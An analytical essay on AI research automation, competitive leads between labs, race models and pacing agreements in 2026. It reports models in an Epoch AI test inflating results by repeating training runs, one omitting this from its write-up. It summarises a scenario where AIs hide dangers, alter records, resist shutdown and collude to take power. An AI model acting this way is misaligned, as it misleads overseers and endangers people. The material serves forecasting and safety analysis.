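The companies also buy from many of the same chip suppliers. Nvidia sells to most of them, and Anthropic rents computing power from two rivals, Google and SpaceX.

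Knowing that something can be done also helps rivals. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that teaching a model to reason at length before answering could make it much better. It published few details of its method, yet by the end of March 2025 DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google had all released strong reasoning models. They may already have been working on the idea, but OpenAI's success gave them good reason to spend more on it.

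Automation could weaken several of these effects. People might understand less of what their AI systems had discovered, so they would have less to tell a new employer. News would also go out of date faster. At a multiplier of 25, if a method took two months to reach a rival, the leader would by then have done over four years of research at the ordinary pace. But a follower with its own AI researchers could test a rumor or reconstruct a method much faster than people could. It is hard to know which would matter more.

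### How much research AI had automated

Until the summer of 2026, public evidence suggested that AI was helping with research less than AI 2027 had predicted. The scenario's multiplier for the end of 2026 was 1.9. In its February review, the AI Futures Project judged that software research was behind pace, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. A randomized trial by METR had found that open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from that period.

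By August, the project's researchers were more confident that AI helped, but still very unsure how much. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI doubled the speed of coding at leading companies. A newer METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speed-up of 4 times, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Employees may overestimate how much their tools help them, but that bias would explain the rise only if it had grown too.

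For its autumn investigation, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on well-defined tasks since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but redactions prevent readers from checking much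 of its reasoning.

The estimate had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they judged to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4%. They all now thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

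The five-month estimate may be too high. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from roughly 2 to 3 around the turn of the year, so by this simpler calculation Anthropic had still overtaken the scenario, but by only a month or two.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Growth in computing power supplies part of the progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In her model, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labor, so this would take four to nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she roughly estimates ten times. Anthropic's staff informally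 reported about twelve times.

OpenAI's figures describe how much its researchers use AI, which is easier to measure than how much AI helps them. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

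*OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (机器之心, 2026) explains that OpenAI added up how long its agents ran and converted the total into eight-hour days. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 of these days per human workday. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. Kahn's article on the post, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), describes the agents as doing three days' work for every day a human researcher works. This makes the figure sound more impressive than it is, because an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful.

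According to OpenAI's November update (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same update to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He compares the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with a projection from benchmark scores. The projection is 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Google's internal figure works out to about nine minutes. When he uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the benchmark estimates are still 33 to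 41 times too high.

Some of this difference comes from the tasks, since real requests can be vague or even impossible. But the result still matters for the compounding argument, because an agent that is reliable for only a few minutes at a time needs a lot of checking, and a company has a limited number of people to do it.

### Can AI do a whole research project?

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training, a harder task than writing code or monitoring a training run. It judged their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the technique in the January paper that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or could search the internet.

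On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for that and excluding gains from repeated runs. The remaining gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. A person would have to check all of this work before relying on it, which would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

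One project cannot represent all of AI research, and both companies had newer models by the time Epoch AI published. The test is also compatible with METR's estimate. An AI that rarely has a good new idea can still double a company's progress if people supply the ideas and it does most of the testing. But the company's speed then still depends heavily on its people, and a slightly better model than a rival's is a smaller advantage than it is in AI 2027.

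### What a two-month lead is worth

METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), provides a rough way to estimate that advantage. Researchers used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

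The two models are 7.5 points apart on the ECI, or 6.4 months at the frontier's usual rate. If the benefit grows steadily with the gap, a two-month lead would make researchers faster by a factor of

$$1.8^{2/6.4} \approx 1.2$$

If the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labor, as Cotra has it, 20% more labor raises that pace by just under 10%. If algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress is about 5% faster. Over a year, the leader would add about two and a half weeks of ordinary progress to its lead over its rival. A competitor could make that up just by releasing its next model a little earlier.

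The calculation relies on one task from a pilot study. That task had a clear goal, and a better model might help less with choosing what to study. But the benefit is unlikely to stay so small. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that each additional ECI point has recently sped up research more than the one before. In AI 2027, a two-month gap in August 2027 separates a multiplier of 25 from a multiplier of 10. So a lead may compound little for years, then a great deal within a few months.

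### Why GPT-4's lead did not compound

The usual historical objection is that OpenAI once had a large lead and lost it. GPT-4 was the best public model for almost a year, and ChatGPT had far more users than its competitors. *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, a post on the economist Brad DeLong's blog, argues that OpenAI should have been able to learn from those users, improve its models and pull further ahead, but that this "simply did not happen."

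The post cites a calculation by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the best model's advantage on the ECI over a model at the 90th percentile has fallen from 26% to 6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ECI has no natural zero, so percentages of a score mean little. At a score around 160, 6% is still eight months of progress. The 90th-percentile model is also not the same as the leader's best rival. But the scores clearly show that OpenAI lost its lead.

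The best reply is that GPT-4 could not do research. In METR's trial, even the tools of early 2025, two years newer than GPT-4, slowed experienced developers down. Having GPT-4 to itself would therefore have done little for OpenAI's research in 2023, and we can't infer from its failure to pull away what would happen with models that can speed research up. This reply answers this version of the objection but not DeLong's own point, which was about learning from users. He seems to be right about that, and his example should also make us cautious about assuming that revenue alone will make a lead permanent.

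The period since October 2025 is a fairer test, because METR thinks AI had begun to contribute by then. OpenAI started ahead on the ECI, with 150.29 to Anthropic's 146.93, but by November 17, 2026, both were at about 174. Both companies sped up. OpenAI gained about 24 points in just over 13 months and Anthropic about 27, or roughly 21 and 24 a year, compared with the frontier's usual 14. The scores come from different versions of the index, so the exact rates are uncertain.

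The compounding argument predicts the opposite, though this is not a decisive test. AI may have contributed little to research until the last few months of the period. Anthropic's models may also have been better for research than their ECI scores suggest, in which case the company with the more useful AI did gain on its rival.

METR's data contain a possible sign that Anthropic was beginning to pull away. The estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the difference might instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

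Public models may also not show a recent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models show a jump with Claude Mythos but otherwise no clear change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. OpenAI measures its own models on a separate internal index, so outsiders cannot tell which company's research has sped up more.

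If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the two companies could reach fully automated research within a month or two of each other, using similar chips and methods, and the gap might stay that long. At a multiplier of 25, however, two months of research would produce more than four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

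## What a close race does to safety, secrecy and government choices

A lead of a month or two limits how long the leader can spend on safety without losing first place, no matter how much research can be done in that time.

### A lead as time for safety

Suppose a company is *L* months ahead of its closest rival and both work at the same pace. If the leader stops improving its models, it has *L* months for tests, monitoring or a safer design before the rival draws level. If it slows to a fraction *p* of its usual pace instead, the lead lasts

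$$\frac{L}{1 - p} \text{ months.}$$

A two-month lead therefore lasts two months if the leader stops completely, four months if it works at half speed and ten months if it works at 80% of full speed. A company that is level with its rival can't slow down for safety without falling behind.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team wants Agent-3 to design a more transparent replacement for Agent-4, even a less capable one, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. In October 2027, executives and some researchers urge a new Oversight Committee of company and government representatives not to stop. They argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, OpenBrain's chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 more safety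 training and closer monitoring, which would let the company keep almost all of its speed.

OpenBrain may have more time than the committee thinks, because DeepCent has fewer chips and might need closer to four months to catch up.

The table adds two American rivals, each one month behind OpenBrain, and leaves DeepCent where it was. It assumes that the companies that keep going make the same advances as quickly as OpenBrain did. A minus sign means OpenBrain has fallen behind.

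| OpenBrain stops for | OpenBrain's lead, with only DeepCent close | OpenBrain's lead, with two American rivals | America's lead over DeepCent, with two American rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |
| A month and a half | 0.5 months | −0.5 months | 1 month |
| Three months | −1 month | −2 months | 1 month |

The American rivals make stopping harder for OpenBrain, which would lose first place after one month instead of two. But the government could more easily order it to stop. However long OpenBrain paused, an American company would still be a month ahead of DeepCent, so the committee would have less reason to fear handing China the lead.

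But stopping only OpenBrain would achieve little, because its rivals would reach Agent-4's level a month later, probably with similar methods and perhaps with the same problem. A useful pause would have to cover all three companies, and its length would again depend on DeepCent.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. When *μ* is large, capability decides most races, but when *μ* is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

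The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs are as follows:

- If the AI works, the winning team gets 1.
- Every other team then gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 they don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.
- If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

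The case closest to AI 2027 is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Let *Δ* be the difference in capability between the best team and the second best. If the best team chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. Staying behind gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as

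$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad \text{which means} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead, and takes none if it is tied with a rival. If the lead halves, the precautions do too, unless the leader was far enough ahead to be completely safe.

Adding teams shortens the lead. The average gap between the best two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), or a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five. The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to show the chance of disaster in a race with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, under three assumptions about what teams know.

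| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every column. More surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Teams without any of this information all choose the same moderate level of safety.

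Less enmity helps a great deal. With three teams and full knowledge, halving *e* reduces the chance of disaster from 53% to 32%.

These rules have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When enmity and *μ* are both low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

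### How well the model fits 2026

The model's assumption about knowledge is fairly accurate. Companies learn each other's benchmark scores within days of a release, and OpenAI's staff had heard about Gemini 3 before it came out. They know less about each other's unreleased models, so the real situation is somewhere between the last two columns of the table.

The model assumes a single finish line, after which the loser never gets another chance, and this doesn't match the real race well. First place on the ECI changed companies five times between January 2025 and September 2026, and companies that fell from first lost some sales and prestige. The assumption could become realistic if the first company to automate its research kept its lead for good, but that would require the lead to compound in a way it has not so far.

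The model also treats safety purely as a disadvantage, but doubts about a company's safeguards can delay it too. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's concerns about Claude Fable 5 kept it off sale for 18 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can even reward caution. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few recruits. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His account is self-interested, though the mechanism is plausible.

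The model is too optimistic about close races in one respect, because in it, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If several companies have dangerous AI systems, a careful leader does not protect anyone from a careless company in second place.

Enmity is hard to measure, but it was probably well below the maximum in 2026, when SpaceX rented chips to Anthropic and Anthropic let Google use Mythos to find flaws in its own software. The model's useful result is the link between the size of a company's lead and the safety precautions it can take without being overtaken. Most of the model's weaknesses don't affect that link, but the percentages in the table should not be read as forecasts.

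### Could a close race be safer?

Armstrong and colleagues count any working AI as a success, whoever controls it. This leaves out one of the main worries in AI 2027, where the White House fears by October 2027 that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and that the company's aims may differ from the country's. If three companies have similar models, it is harder for any of them to dictate terms to customers, the government or the public.

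A close race can also make it easier for outsiders to check companies' claims. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to let the British AI Security Institute see its models before deployment. But it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the institute learns nothing about the most important models, which OpenBrain keeps internal. In 2026 the institute tested both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and could compare them on the same tasks. Researchers at Amazon found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. A company with rivals has more reason to prove its claims, and testers can check those claims against rivals' models, though none of these checks required a close race.

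Competition also gets new models to the public sooner. In AI 2027, the public first hears of Agent-4 when a whistleblower leaks a memo, and foreign allies are furious to learn they have been looking at obsolete models. In 2026, the public heard about Mythos from Anthropic and got a comparable model nine weeks later. People who can use a model themselves depend less on its developer to tell them what it can do.

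The same competition puts pressure on testing. OpenAI reportedly released GPT-5.2 early after Gemini 3 came out. That is evidence of pressure on release dates, but OpenAI denied rushing, and the early release does not prove that it skipped or shortened any safety test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks worse. He says in the sequel that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, a company further ahead could have borne the losses from such caution more easily.

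Close competition encourages companies to release their models, as Max Harms expected, because holding back a product lets a rival sell one first. But it also gives them more reason to hide their research methods. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report are one example. A company years ahead of everyone would have less to fear from publishing. The public may therefore see new models quickly but learn less about how companies build them and how fast they are improving.

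### A scenario with three American companies

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a January 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, explores a closer race than AI 2027. Its author thought that several companies were "jockeying for the lead" and would probably still be doing so in 2027. In the scenario, two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are each one month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. China is more than six months behind until it steals OpenBrain's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and consider them at least plausible.

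The companies are under intense pressure to release their models. Some executives want more time to fix faults, but they lose out to others who argue that the companies need the revenue and investment to keep building datacenters. NeuroMorph's model then updates the software that a hospital network uses to dispense medication. It removes a rarely used safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph finds that the model had detected the danger and did not report it.

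The accident leads to more caution. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market and raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 4% to 9%. Congress requires companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for national security tests. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

OpenBrain is less careful, and its Agent-4 is secretly working against it. When a memo about this leaks in October, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Agent-4 has altered its records, so human experts find the results ambiguous, but the President shuts Agent-4 down anyway. The President can do this partly because Elaris has another powerful model.

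The shutdown comes too late, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and has allied with DeepCent's AI. It spreads more copies around the world and offers help to governments that fear American dominance. After a drone attack on a datacenter and threats of nuclear war, the three AIs make a deal. Humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the two misaligned AIs take the other three quarters.

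Humans survive in the new scenario, unlike in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but the close race is only one reason. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the government is somewhat more competent and that Agent-4 resists being shut down, so it does not isolate the effect of a close race.

Notes published with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* predict three main effects of a close race. Companies will be more reluctant to slow down, which makes a catastrophe more likely. They will also release powerful models earlier, which probably makes a catastrophe less likely because society will notice the danger. Finally, there will be a wider variety of powerful AIs, which raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is not, so the overall effect of this variety is uncertain.

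The author gave little weight to the first effect because OpenBrain already uses only 3% of its computing power for alignment in *AI 2027*, so extra competition cannot reduce it by much. This is a reasonable adaptation of the original story, but it makes close races look safer than they would if the leader had started with a larger share for safety. The author also says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found the sudden upheaval and treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he said such things happen quite often in the team's wargames.

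### What the government can do

In AI 2027, the government controls the most advanced AI in America mainly through its contract with OpenBrain. It uses the contract to require security clearances and later to create the Oversight Committee. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs down after the company's staff protest.

The real government had no such arrangement in 2026. It asked Anthropic informally not to share Mythos more widely, then used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. While Fable 5 was unavailable, customers could still buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was almost as good. A government that depended on a single company several months ahead of the rest would have lost much more by shutting down that company's model. A government therefore loses less by restraining one company when the race is close. But restraining the technology is harder,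 because every company near the front has to comply.

Merging the companies would be one way around this problem. If necessary, officials in AI 2027 would seize the trailing companies' datacenters for OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

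In AI 2027, OpenBrain is the obvious choice to receive the datacenters because it is so far ahead. In the January 2026 scenario, the President has to choose between companies, and he uses the same law to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris because Elara-3 seems more trustworthy, even though Agent-4 had been more capable. In a real race between evenly matched companies, officials would have to make that choice with much weaker evidence, and each company would lobby to be the one that survived.

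A merger would also have created a smaller developer than the one in *AI 2027*. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest American developers together used about 38% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The government could have exceeded that share only by taking chips from other users, such as cloud companies' customers.

Armstrong and colleagues think the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. In their model, this lengthens the expected lead and so makes the winner more careful. In practice, rivals also limit the winner's power and give the government an alternative when a model looks dangerous, and a merger would remove them. A merger makes most sense if the main danger is a rushed, misaligned AI. Someone who worries more about a few people controlling a well-behaved AI would want to keep the companies separate.

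### Attempts to slow down together

If no company can afford to slow down alone, the obvious remedy is an agreement. AI developers discussed one several times in 2026.

Anthropic's first call, in June, met with suspicion. Scientific American pointed out that it came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Another skeptic doubted that rivals would cooperate and gave an American example: "Elon Musk would never slow down."

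On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a discussion of the letter, quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Another person quoted there supported the idea but did not know how anyone would measure the speed limit for AI development.

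Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access, and democratic governments to manage the pace of AI with the industry. He also wanted America to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

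OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk all backed the call. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers, after years of feuding, took only nine hours to endorse a slower pace. The skeptic's prediction about Musk was wrong, at least about what he would say.

Endorsing a slower pace had no immediate effect on what the companies released. By November 17 both Anthropic and OpenAI had released much better models, and the frontier had moved faster than usual. The companies were probably already developing these models in September, so the releases are not a fair test of their sincerity.

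Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He said that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in first place has an interest in a rule that slows everyone equally, because the rule would preserve the current order. Whether Anthropic was in first place depends on the measure. It was ahead of OpenAI in revenue, but GPT-6 Astra had given OpenAI a 1.7-month lead on the ECI nine days before the essay came out.

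In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Under one proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

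Parekh reports that a 14-day version of the speed limit was already in effect inside Anthropic. The difference between that period and 60 to 90 days is consistent with a close race. When a company took first place on the ECI, its lead that day was usually between three weeks and two and a half months. A company can usually wait 14 days by itself without losing first place, but it could easily lose it by waiting 60 to 90 days, unless the law makes its rivals wait too.

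The wait would set a company back by less than its full length, because people and older models would keep working. The setback would be largest when the new model was much better at research than the old one. The company would then be most tempted to skip the wait, but the reasons for waiting would also be strongest.

The plan had little support outside Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect the leading companies. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, so the plan's prospects could change.

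Meanwhile, the White House had obtained a weaker agreement. On September 29 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

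Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", so a company could miss a deadline without breaking the law. The four goals concern how companies check their models and don't limit how fast they build new ones. Still, shared rules for testing can reduce the pressure to rush safety checks, because a company loses less by spending a month on an audit if its rivals must do the same. The accord also covers every American company that was near the front in 2026, while a deal with a single leader like OpenBrain would have covered only that company.

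### Rivals at home and in China

Agreements among American companies do not include the Chinese rival that worries the committee in *AI 2027*. The scenario predicted China's lag well. It puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, before China steals Agent-2. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. It put the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, about four months behind in 2026.

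The gap varied a lot from month to month. The table compares the closest American rival with the best Chinese model on three dates, using the ECI.

| Date | Leader | Closest American rival | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | OpenAI | 6.4 months behind | 2.5 months behind |
| April 23, 2026 | OpenAI | 5.0 months behind | 9.2 months behind |
| End of August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.7 months behind | 4.4 months behind |

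Chinese developers came closest to the lead in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's nearest rival was Chinese for five weeks and American from then on. Benchmark tuning may make the gap between Chinese and American models in August 2026 look smaller than it was. The new models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November left Chinese developers a good deal further behind, unless one of them has released something much better since.

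Domestic rivals therefore put more pressure on the leading companies in 2026 than Chinese ones did. The domestic rivals were closer and competed for the same business customers and investors. OpenAI's code red after Gemini 3 seems to have disrupted its plans more than the one it declared over DeepSeek in 2025.

China matters more to the question of whether America as a whole should slow down. At the end of August 2026, Anthropic could have stopped for only about three weeks before OpenAI caught up. If every American company had stopped together, the best Chinese developer would have needed over four months to catch up with Anthropic at the frontier's usual pace. Amodei cites this competition as one reason for rejecting a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

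A single wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within a four-month lead over China. Two or three in a row might exceed it if each one stopped American progress completely and Chinese developers continued at full speed. Neither is likely, because American research would continue during the waits and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. Export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, would also limit their computing power. But some people dispute even the controls. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China all year, according to Parekh.
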